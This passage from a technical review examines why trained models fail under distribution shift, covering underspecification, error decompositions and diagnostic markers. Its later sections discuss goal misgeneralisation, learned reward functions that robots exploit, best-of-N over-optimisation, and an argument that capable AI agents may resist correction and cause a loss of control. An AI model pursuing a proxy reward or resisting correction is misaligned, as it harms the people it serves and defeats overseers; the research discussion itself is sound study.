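Accuracy varied more than twenty times as much across the ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to which copies would do well on pixelated ones. Held-out error therefore did not determine how well a copy would handle pixelated images, which matters in deployment. But most of the drop in accuracy was common to all the copies, since the mean fell by 56 percentage points and the standard deviation across copies was only 2.4 points.

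The shared loss could be structural, or it could come from an inductive bias that every copy shares. In the earlier example with x and x³, every run that starts from zero makes the same error at x = 3, even though other predictors are perfect on P and also correct at x = 3. Agreement between seeds is therefore not evidence that the data forced the failure. D'Amour and colleagues say that their procedure explores only some of the tied predictors, and they call it a conservative test.

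The same paper reports similar effects in other tasks. Ten networks for detecting eye disease differed more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from training than on ordinary test images. Among 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure, performance on British people had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with performance on people from other backgrounds. In a test of which person a pronoun refers to, 100 language models were all between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. But the correlation between their gender associations for different jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

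A team might train many copies of a network from different random seeds and keep the one that does best on a stress test, but that copy may not do as well on another test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often a proof guarantees that small changes to an input will not change a network's answer. Seeds that did well on one set of handwritten digits also did well on another, but for the Mars Frost dataset the correlation between results on two test sets was as low as 31.1%. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that a claim that one medical-imaging model beats another needs stronger evidence once variation between seeds is included.

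### Blaming the architecture or the data

Two studies from 2025 reach opposite conclusions about why transformers fail on unfamiliar inputs. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, trained small transformers to judge whether every number in a sequence is positive. The training numbers came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The networks did well on new sequences of this kind but failed when a sequence contained a much larger number. The researchers attribute this failure to Softmax, the function that decides how much weight each item in a sequence receives.

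Softmax makes each item's weight proportional to the exponential of its score. In a sequence of 20 numbers, one that scores 10 points above the rest receives more than 99.9% of the weight. When a sequence contained the number 70, the network gave that number virtually all the weight, so any negative numbers had almost no effect and the network classified the sequence as all positive.

Several results support this account of the mechanism. Networks with only attention layers failed in the same way as full transformers. The network also identified the sign of a large number on its own without error at any scale. Naim and colleagues then replaced Softmax with SSA, a function whose weights grow more slowly with the scores. After training on the same kind of data, the networks with SSA made fewer errors on large numbers and long sequences. The architecture therefore influences which predictor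 training finds.

The paper also calls the failure architectural, and describes Softmax saturation as "a fundamental architectural limitation". This would mean that no weights could make a Softmax network handle the new inputs, which the evidence doesn't show. None of the small Softmax networks was trained on large numbers to see whether it could learn the task. The mathematics doesn't rule out suitable weights either. A Softmax layer whose scores are all zero gives every number equal weight, however large the numbers are. Other layers can first reduce each number to roughly its sign, so suitable weights probably exist for sequences of limited length. The paper acknowledges that the weights that produce the scores seldom received large values in training.

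Naim and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B, a language model that uses Softmax, on small numbers only. It handled large numbers, though it still failed on sequences longer than those in training. The test used only a few batches, and the model had seen many numbers before fine-tuning. It also receives numbers as text, whereas the small networks multiply each number by a vector, so a larger number produces a larger internal signal. The comparison suggests that the small networks' failure on large numbers depends on how numbers enter the network, although Naim and colleagues say it does not result from data representation.

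Removing Softmax alone did not solve the problem. In a second task, the network had to infer a linear function from examples. When the function's coefficients were ten times as spread out as in training, the squared error was 45 with Softmax and 79 with a version of attention that does not use it. SSA did better, but it still performed poorly when both the inputs and the functions changed substantially. In language models with 114 million weights, SSA lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 10% both on text like the training data and on other text. These results give no evidence that SSA helps more on unfamiliar text.

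Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, attribute the failure to the training data instead. Their networks learned to apply two operations to short strings of letters, writing out the intermediate steps. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. After training on three of the four ways to apply two operations in a row, the networks got the whole answer right in 100% of familiar cases but only 0.01% of cases with the fourth combination. A little fine-tuning quickly fixed this, even though unseen combinations made up only about 0.015% of the data. The class could therefore represent the new combination and training could find it, which the Softmax study did not check.

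Zhao and colleagues hypothesise that success depends on how much the test data differ from the training data, rather than on architecture or scale. They found similar failures in networks with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, which is good evidence that size alone doesn't help. But they compared only GPT and LLaMA architectures, which are both transformers. A system with a separate module for each operation should be able to combine the operations in any order after learning from the same examples.

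They also offer a theorem that bounds the test error by the sum of the training error, a multiple of the distance between the two distributions, P and Q, and a term that shrinks with the number of examples. As they state it, the theorem doesn't account for the network having been fitted to those examples. When P and Q are the same and there are 50,000 examples, it would imply with 95% confidence that a network with no training errors has a test error of at most about 0.5%. But the networks that memorised random labels on CIFAR-10 had a test error of about 90%. For a combination that never appeared in training, the distance is at its maximum and the theorem guarantees nothing, so it doesn't predict the failure either.

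Naim and colleagues changed the scoring function and kept the training data the same, whereas Zhao and colleagues changed the data and compared only similar architectures. Both found that the factor they varied mattered. Training Softmax and SSA networks on both narrow and wide ranges of numbers could separate the two influences. If the Softmax network did well after training on the wide range, its class would contain a good predictor, and its earlier failure would have come from the combination of Softmax with narrow data. If it did badly, the class might be inadequate, or training might have failed to find the right weights.

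## Decompositions designed for a change of data

Training error and held-out error describe a model only under the training distribution P, so explaining a failure under the deployment distribution Q requires measurements that involve Q. Several research groups have split the rise in error between two distributions into parts they can estimate. Like the three-part identity, these splits add and subtract intermediate errors, and whether a part indicates a cause depends on which intermediate errors the researchers chose.

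### A second ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. Many had chosen a network's settings by its score on those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

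Let P be the distribution that produced the original images and Q the one that produced the new images. For any model,

new test error − old test error = [R_P − old test error] + [R_Q − R_P] + [new test error − R_Q]

- The **adaptivity gap**, R_P − old test error, is the amount by which the old test error understates the risk because people chose models by it.
- The **distribution gap**, R_Q − R_P, is the effect of any systematic difference between the two sets of images.
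- The **generalisation gap**, new test error − R_Q, is here only the sampling error of the new test set, not the difference between held-out error and training error.

Every model did worse on the new images. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Test set | Model | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet (the best tested) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
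| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (the best tested) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (an early deep network) | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

The drops are too large to be explained by chance, because sampling error on the new sets is only about one percentage point either way. Results from a single model can't distinguish the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. The later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same test images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If tuning had caused the drops, each extra point on the old images should have gone with less than one point on the new ones.

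A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because uniformly harder images can also produce it. Making every image slightly harder lowers a very accurate classifier's accuracy by fewer points than a weaker classifier's, because the accurate one gets most images right by a wide margin. In a simple model described by Recht and colleagues, each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, and accuracies fall on a straight line after conversion to the probit scale. This scale replaces a percentage with the point on a standard bell curve below which that percentage lies. On it, PyramidNet and the random-features method both drop by 0.45, so the later model shows neither an advantage nor a penalty. On ImageNet, PNASNet drops by 0.36 and AlexNet by 0.31. The difference could come from a little adaptive overfitting or from a wider spread of difficulty among the new images.

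The researchers have more direct evidence for the distribution gap. They asked paid online workers whether each candidate image showed its supposed class, and defined an image's selection frequency as the share who said it did. They then drew three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled candidates.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
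|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule alone moves accuracy by 14 points, enough to account for the whole drop. Recht and colleagues therefore favour the distribution gap as the explanation, but they acknowledge that tuning might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Ruling this out would require a test set drawn from the original P, such as a withheld part of the original collection.

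### Disputes about the new images

The first row of that table reports an average frequency of 0.73, close to the 0.71 measured for the original images in the same exercise. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the new images were nevertheless harder to recognise. Only about ten workers had judged each candidate, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The candidates came from a pool with many poor images, whereas the original set had already been filtered. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a candidate than for an original image.

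Their simplified model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose true frequencies average 0.5 in the pool and 0.6 in the original set, with a particular spread around each average. Matching on the judgements of ten workers produces a new set with 71% of its frequencies from the original distribution and 29% from the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the original's share rises to 91%.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again, and found average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After adjusting for this difference, they estimate that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remain. The slope falls from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so it no longer clearly exceeds 1. They could not divide the remainder between adaptivity and distribution, because nobody can measure R_P separately from the old test error.

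After this correction, the distribution gap is still the main explanation, because having images that people recognise less readily is a real difference between Q and P. But most of that gap is now attributed to an unintended effect of how the images were selected, so the drop is weaker evidence that classifiers would fail on a faithful copy of their own test set.

In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) later disputed the scoring. They report that about 48% of the new ImageNet images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the original ones. Ordinary scoring accepts only one label, so it penalises correct answers more often on the new images. Across 315 models, accuracy dropped by roughly 6 to 14 points under ordinary scoring. When any valid label counted as correct, it dropped by 0 to 11 points,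 and by less than one point for 78 of the models. Some gap remained even between original and new images with the same number of labels.

However, the two sets of multiple labels came from different annotation projects, and more answers count as correct when annotators accept more labels per image. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier check of 1,000 images from each set that found much closer shares of images with multiple labels, 30.0% for the original images and 34.4% for the new ones. Volkov and colleagues' relabelling also found several classes in a third of the original images. Part of the narrowing may therefore come from differences between the annotators.

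### Refitting the last layer

Testing a network on new data shows how much its performance drops, but not which part of the network causes the drop. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that are trained on several domains, such as several hospitals, and then tested on a domain they have not seen. It splits each network into the earlier layers, which turn an input into a representation, and the last layer, a linear classifier that turns the representation into a label. Freezing the representation and refitting only the last layer shows how well the network could have done with that representation.

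The split uses four errors. The percentages in the table are invented, and each part is the increase over the row above.

| Error measured on | Last layer | Error | Part of the final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | As trained | 2% | Training underfitting: 2 |
| Unseen domains | Best possible for the unseen domains | 5% | Inseparable test representations: 3 |
| Unseen domains | Best possible for training and unseen domains together | 11% | Training–test misalignment: 6 |
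| Unseen domains | As trained | 30% | Classifier that does not carry over: 19 |

If no last layer can separate the classes in the unseen domains, the representation has lost information needed to separate them. If one last layer would work for the unseen domains and another for the training domains, but no single layer would work for both, the representation arranges the classes inconsistently across domains. If a single layer would work for both, the remaining error arises because training picked a different one.

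The names "training underfitting" and "inseparability" can mislead. Galstyan and colleagues measure training underfitting on held-out examples from the training domains, so it also includes any Bayes risk and overfitting. Inseparability is relative to the representation that this run learned. The architecture may have been able to learn a better one, so inseparability isn't approximation error in the sense of the three-part identity.

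They applied the split to ordinary training and to six methods designed for unseen domains, several of which push the network towards representations that look the same in every domain. In one dataset, Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit has its own artificial colour within a domain, but the colours change between domains. Most methods made the training domains indistinguishable and still got more than 80% of the digits in the unseen domain wrong. Underfitting and inseparability were close to zero, so nearly all the error came from misalignment or from a classifier that did not carry over.

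Low inseparability does not prove that these networks had learned the shapes of digits, because a last layer refitted to the unseen domain can use the new colours, which identify the digits as reliably as the old ones did. The split cannot distinguish a representation that keeps the right information from one that keeps a cue that happens to work within each domain.

One method did succeed on Colored MNIST. It penalises any information about the domain in the representation, and with a strong penalty its error was 9% on both the training domains and the unseen one. With a weaker penalty, the error on the unseen domain barely changed during training and stayed above 70%, but it gradually shifted from underfitting to the other three parts. Diagnosing the error early in that run would therefore have led to a different remedy than diagnosing it at the end.

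The pattern was different on Camelyon-17, where the task is to detect tumours in small images of lymph-node tissue. The dataset has 450,000 images from five hospitals, three of which supplied the training data. For the networks that did well, inseparability was the largest part of the error on an unseen hospital, and it varied widely between random seeds. It became unstable only after training had made the hospitals hard to tell apart, so training for this similarity may have damaged the representation, though Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link is unclear.

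They then froze a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs and trained only a last layer on the tissue images. The table gives errors in per cent on the two unseen hospitals.

| Training | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, from random weights | 16.4 | 28.7 |
| Last layer only | 13.8 | 7.7 |
| Last layer only, without weight decay | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| Last layer refitted using unseen hospitals (estimate) | 12.3 | 6.2 |

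The frozen network also had a different architecture and was trained on far more varied images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing. The bottom row of the table is meant to estimate the lowest error that the frozen representation allows, but the estimate for the fourth hospital was 12.3%, and an ordinary last layer reached 9.7% there. The estimate can be too high because refitting is itself a training run on a finite sample, with its own estimation and optimisation errors.

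### Separating a change in inputs from a change in the rule

Refitting the last layer locates an error within the network. A team may instead want to know whether the inputs changed or the rule linking them to outcomes did, because the remedies differ. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for estimating how much each change contributes to a drop in performance.

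The difficulty is that one can compare the old rule with the new one only on inputs that occur under both distributions. They therefore define a shared distribution S, which favours inputs that are common under both P and Q. If an input has probability p under P and q under Q, its probability under S is proportional to

pq / (p + q)

An input that never occurs under one of the distributions gets no weight. Consider an invented diagnostic model that moves from one clinic to another:

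| Patients | Share at old clinic (P) | Share at new clinic (Q) | Share under S | Error at old clinic | Error at new clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 40 to 70 | 40% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Over 70 | 0% | 30% | 0% | – | 50% |

For patients under 40, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.2, and for those aged 40 to 70 it gives 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.2, so each group makes up half of S. The model's overall error is 11% at the old clinic and 30% at the new one. The split moves from one to the other in three steps:

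1. Change the patients from P to S and keep the old clinic's error rates. The error rises from 11% to 12.5%, because S has more patients of a kind that was already difficult.
2. Keep the patients at S and switch to the new clinic's error rates. The error rises to 20%, and these 7.5 points measure the change in the rule.
3. Change the patients from S to Q. The error rises to 30%, mainly because of the patients over 70.

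Real inputs have too many features for such a table. Cai and colleagues instead train a second classifier to predict whether an input came from P or Q. They then weight each patient in proportion to the classifier's probability that a patient with the same features came from the other clinic. Calculating the weights doesn't require outcomes, but measuring the model's error at the new clinic does. The method also fails if P and Q have no inputs in common.

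They tested it on census data, predicting whether people have a job, and on satellite images, predicting land use. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Change of data | Inputs, P to S | Rule | Inputs, S to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education not recorded | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25, to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25, to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
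| Older to newer satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Older to newer satellite images, DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

The census examples used deliberately constructed shifts, so the results could be checked. The split correctly attributed the drop in performance to the rule in the first row and to the inputs in the next two. Remedies matched to these causes also helped. Recording education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, and adding people of all ages to the second training set raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

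The two input terms are less reliable for choosing a remedy. Cai and colleagues recommend reweighting old data when the step from P to S causes a large drop in performance, and collecting new data when the step from S to Q does. In the third row, the drop from S to Q is more than twice the drop from P to S, yet reweighting alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The variables the team records also affect what counts as a change in the rule. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment. If the team doesn't record education, two people with identical records have different chances of a job in the two states, so a difference in the population looks like a difference in the rule.

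The satellite rows show the same thing for representations. In these rows, the split uses the network's own representations of the images as inputs. DANN is a training method that makes the representations of old and new images hard to distinguish. It reduced the loss from changed inputs but increased the loss from a changed rule, and did not improve accuracy on the new images. The photographs and their labels were the same in both rows, so the split reflects both the change itself and how a particular network encodes it.

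### Warning signs inside the network

More recently, researchers have looked for a single measurement that tracks failure. In *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each channel in a layer of the network contributes to the correct class's score for each test image. They compare this pattern with the average pattern for that class in training. Across several networks and image collections, the size of the deviation correlated with the gap between training and test performance, with correlation coefficients nearly always above 0.8.

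The formula uses each test image's true label, and a team with those labels can measure the error directly. Some of the correlation may also follow from the formula itself, because the contributions add up approximately to the score of the correct class, and an image is misclassified when another class scores higher. Deng and colleagues find that ordinary test errors, changes of domain and reliance on shortcuts all lie along one continuous scale of deviation. The scale gives a common measure of severity, but a value on it does not show which of these problems a network has.

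In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) measure only how a network represents images from P, so they need no data from Q. The images of each class form a cloud of points in the network's second-to-last layer. One marker, effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud varies, with more weight on the points that matter for separating the classes. Another, effective utility, is low when the network has compressed the clouds inefficiently. Low values of both are supposed to warn that the network has specialised too narrowly.

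To test the markers, they trained many networks on CIFAR-10 with different architectures, optimisers and settings. All had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network and fitted a new last layer to classes the network had never seen, from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The two markers predicted the new layer's accuracy much more consistently than CIFAR-10 test accuracy did.

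A second test used published ImageNet networks, each with an older set of weights and a newer set that is more accurate on ImageNet. For 14 architectures, the markers clearly indicated one set over the other, and Chou and colleagues compared the two sets on nine other image collections. The markers were right in 92 of the 126 comparisons, or 73%. By the accuracies they list, choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy would have been right in only 40.

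That result is a useful warning against choosing by ImageNet accuracy, but weaker evidence for the markers. The markers pointed to the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, and always choosing the older weights would have been right 85 times. Eight of the architectures also belong to one family, RegNet. For the two largest vision transformers, the markers were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons.

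The markers also predict only one kind of failure, poor transfer to new classes. On corrupted versions of familiar images, test accuracy under P was the best predictor, but it wasn't always a good one, as D'Amour and colleagues had found with pixelated images.

No measurement on P can predict every failure. Poudel proves a version of this for data that alternate between calm and crisis. If all the training data come from calm periods, two worlds can produce identical training data and still differ in a crisis. Any learner must then do badly in at least one of them, however much data it has. A diagnostic computed from the same data would give the same forecast in both worlds. It can succeed only where past experience has shown how its measurements relate to the kind of change that occurs.

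### Labels from Q and the order of comparison

Apart from such markers, these methods need labelled examples from Q. A few labels are enough to detect a large rise in error but may not be enough to divide it into parts. With 100 labelled patients from the new clinic, an error rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. It would be impossible to tell whether the rule (7.5 points) contributed more or less than the patients over 70 and other changes in the mix (10 points).

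Even with unlimited labels, the shares depend on the order of comparison, as they did in Dubois and colleagues' split. Suppose 20% of the new clinic's patients are under 40, 80% are between 40 and 70, and none are over 70. With the same error rates as before, the model's error rises from 11% to 26%.

| Order | Due to the patients | Due to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Change the patients first | 6 | 9 |
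| Change the rule first | 8 | 7 |
| Go through the shared distribution S | 6.8 | 8.2 |

The first two orders lead to opposite conclusions about which change matters more. Cai and colleagues measure part of the change in inputs under the old rule and part under the new one, a division they admit is "somewhat arbitrary". They also mention a method based on Shapley values, which average each change's contribution over all possible orders. Here the averages would be 7 points for the patients and 8 for the rule. Changing only the patients would add 6 points to the error and changing only the rule would add 7, so 2 of the 15 points arise only when both change. Each order assigns those 2 points to whichever change comes second, and the average divides them equally by convention.

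## Inferring what objective a model has learned from its errors

Some researchers use the three-part decomposition to draw conclusions about what a trained model aims at. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, start from the decomposition and end by calling for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Machine-learning researchers commonly assume that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. Stated exactly, this Objective Satisfaction Assumption says that the returned model has the lowest population risk of all functions, so its excess risk is zero.
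2. The excess risk is the sum of the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors, and none of these can be negative.
3. In practice none of them is zero, because networks are finite, data are limited and often biased, and training stops short of the minimum.
4. The assumption therefore almost surely fails, however well the developers specified the objective.
5. The objective is itself only a proxy for what the developers want, because nobody can write human preferences down completely as a formula.
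6. Optimising a proxy hard enough can make the result worse by the true goal, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Nobody can tell in advance when this will begin.
7. A capable agent has reason to keep itself running and resist correction, whatever its goal, so such a failure could lead to an irreversible loss of control. Developers should therefore limit optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent.

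### Errors that cancel

Step 2 is wrong about the optimisation error, which can be negative, as Rosenberg notes. Suppose the outcomes are pure noise with mean 0, the class contains the constants, and the loss is squared error. The sample mean is 0.6, but training starts and stops at the constant 0. This is the Bayes predictor, so the approximation error is zero. The empirical risk minimiser, 0.6, has a risk 0.36 above the Bayes risk, so the estimation error is 0.36 and the optimisation error is −0.36. The trained model is therefore optimal for its objective even though two of the three errors are non-zero.

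A non-zero approximation error alone would make the assumption false, because a negative optimisation error can at most cancel the estimation error. Maier and colleagues argue that the approximation error is never zero because perfect approximation requires infinitely large networks. That is true of some targets, but a finite network can represent others exactly, as the hand-built BERT did with logic puzzles.

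Exact optimality is still unlikely in practice. The counterexample works only because training starts at the best constant. If training started at a random point on a continuous scale and took the same kind of steps, it would almost never stop exactly at 0. Exact optimality is easier to reach in classification, because many weight settings give the same labels. If one class lies entirely below −1 and the other entirely above 1, any threshold in between classifies every example correctly. But no one expects a language model to match the true probabilities of text exactly, so step 4 is almost certainly right about such models, even though step 2 does not prove it.

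### Excess risk and goals

Step 4 shows very little about a model's goals. A weather model whose forecasts are all 0.01 degrees too high fails the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, but it would be odd to conclude that it has a different objective. Maier and colleagues note that some writers call any difference between the trained model and the Bayes predictor "inner misalignment". This usage covers rounding errors as well as harmful aims. Whether the errors are consistent does not settle what the model's objective is either, because a lack of ability can also cause consistent errors, as critics of *The Hot Mess of AI* pointed out.

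A small excess risk also does not show how a model will behave outside the training distribution P. The predictor 0.25x + 0.25x³ had no excess risk in training but an excess risk of 36 at x = 3.

Maier and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining the population as whatever the model meets after deployment. Their estimation error then includes the effects of both a limited sample and any difference between P and the deployment distribution Q. Even unlimited data from P may not remove all of this error, as in the toy problem where only x = −1 occurs in deployment. A team that saw only the total would not know whether to collect more data from P or different data.

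*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) separates two causes of error in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns from people's preferences to score answers, and a language model then trains to get high scores. The paper's error bound has a sampling term, which shrinks as the number of prompts grows. A second term, which more prompts do not reduce, measures the difference between the answers the reward model learned from and those the language model now gives. A third term comes from clipping a penalty used in training.

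### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can do well in training and then competently pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; published 2022) describes an agent trained on a video game whose only reward was for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, as opposed to a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts senselessly.

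The objectives "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward on every training level, so no number of held-out levels of the same kind can distinguish them. This is a case of underspecification in which the unintended predictor is also capable.

Even after the failure, it was unclear whether the agent had learned to move right or to head for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it in all 114 trials where it got that far. But the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values just before the wall. The critic and the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

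In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the term without assuming that a model has an internal goal or desire. Their definition requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting but behave there in a way that fits a different task. In one of their examples, an agent is rewarded for collecting apples and penalised when monsters hit it, and it can pick up shields for protection. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. The shorter episodes contained enough information to distinguish the goals, since apples earned rewards and shields never did, but an agent that overvalued shields could still perform well in them.

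More recent work suggests that such preferences follow patterns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. When they tested the agents with pairs of objects, one score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, even though training had not required the preferences to be so orderly.

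Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. An agent's training history therefore contains information that its errors on the latest task do not. Brown and Young used that history to predict preferences with a model that tracks only a few quantities. Some patterns may be specific to the set-up, though. Brown and Young's agents usually favoured shape over colour, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

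### Training that selects between policies

Training can also improve a model on one set of tasks and ruin it on another that requires the same knowledge. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced this effect in a language model with a billion weights. Every prompt was a multiple-choice question labelled A or B. They first fine-tuned the model to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. They then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the character's name.

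| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning on A |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given as Alice | about 50% | almost 100% |
| Accuracy on A | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy on B | 40% | 0% |

The questions were the same under both labels, so the model still had the knowledge it needed for B. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

Barzdukas and colleagues explain this as a change in which policy the model expresses, with the policies themselves left much as they were. In their idealised version, policy i has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. Each weight depends on an adjustable score, and gradient ascent changes that score at the rate

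wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the policy's average reward on the training tasks and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. The scores of policies with below-average rewards fall, and the weight of every policy that falls short of the best reward eventually approaches zero. If several policies tie for the best reward, those with more weight at the start gain on the others. A third character who answered every question correctly would tie with Alice on A, so the reward alone would not favour that character over her.

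The proof assumes that the policies stay fixed. The accuracy figures are consistent with this, since the trained model did about as well on A as the original model had (65%) before it learned to imitate the characters. One could confirm that Bob's policy survived by making the trained model begin its answers with "I am Bob" and checking that it still answers B questions correctly.

In another version, the labels were years. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 improved accuracy on each of those years but left it at zero for 2027. The setup made this result likely, because none of the policies in the mixture answered questions from 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues call their examples artificial and present them as proof that such failures can occur. They don't estimate how common the failures are.

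### Learned reward functions

In RLHF and similar methods, the objective is a trained model, so a low held-out error may make it seem safe to optimise. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on about 52,000 comparisons of simulated robot behaviour, then trained robots to maximise either the learned reward or the true one.

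| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a low signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, rather than a short distance between them. Both measures fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot got a higher score for moving the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

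A simplified version shows how a small average error can lead to large regret, the true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. Suppose the spoon is in front of the face in 99.9% of the training data and behind the head in 0.1%. The true reward is 0.9 in front and 0 behind, while the learned reward is also 0.9 in front but 1 behind. The learned reward's mean squared error on the training distribution is only 0.001. But a robot that maximises the learned reward will always move the spoon behind the head and earn a true reward of 0. Its regret is therefore 0.9, the largest possible.

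Tang and colleagues prove a bound that covers this case:

average reward error under the new policy ≤ C × √(mean squared error in training)

C is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio of how often the new policy produces each situation to how often that situation occurs in the training data. For the robot, the ratio is 1,000 behind the head and 0 in front, so C is about 31.6. Multiplying C by the square root of 0.001, which is about 0.0316, gives a bound of 1, exactly the learned reward's error behind the head. If the policy produces situations that never occur in the training data, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

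Optimisation can also happen without further training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest learned reward. If 0.1% of answers have a mistakenly high reward, the chance of returning one is 0.1% with a single sample but 63% with 1,000. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found that accuracy on mathematics problems first rose with N and then fell. They also developed a method that limits how strongly it favours high rewards that may be mistaken, and proved that its performance does not get worse in this way as N grows.

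Poor results can come from a failure in training even when the reward model is right. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce. Tien and colleagues ruled out a training failure by checking that the learned reward scored the robots' bad behaviour above the good behaviour.

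### From an imperfect proxy to a limit on optimisation

Step 6 of the argument by Maier and colleagues generalises from such failures. It relies on a simple model in which the proxy equals the true goal plus an error, and optimisation means keeping only the candidates with the highest proxy scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. If the errors are heavy-tailed, for example following a power law, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive. If the goal and the errors are normally distributed, the paper's rough rule is that the proxy remains informative until one selects only about one candidate in 50 billion.

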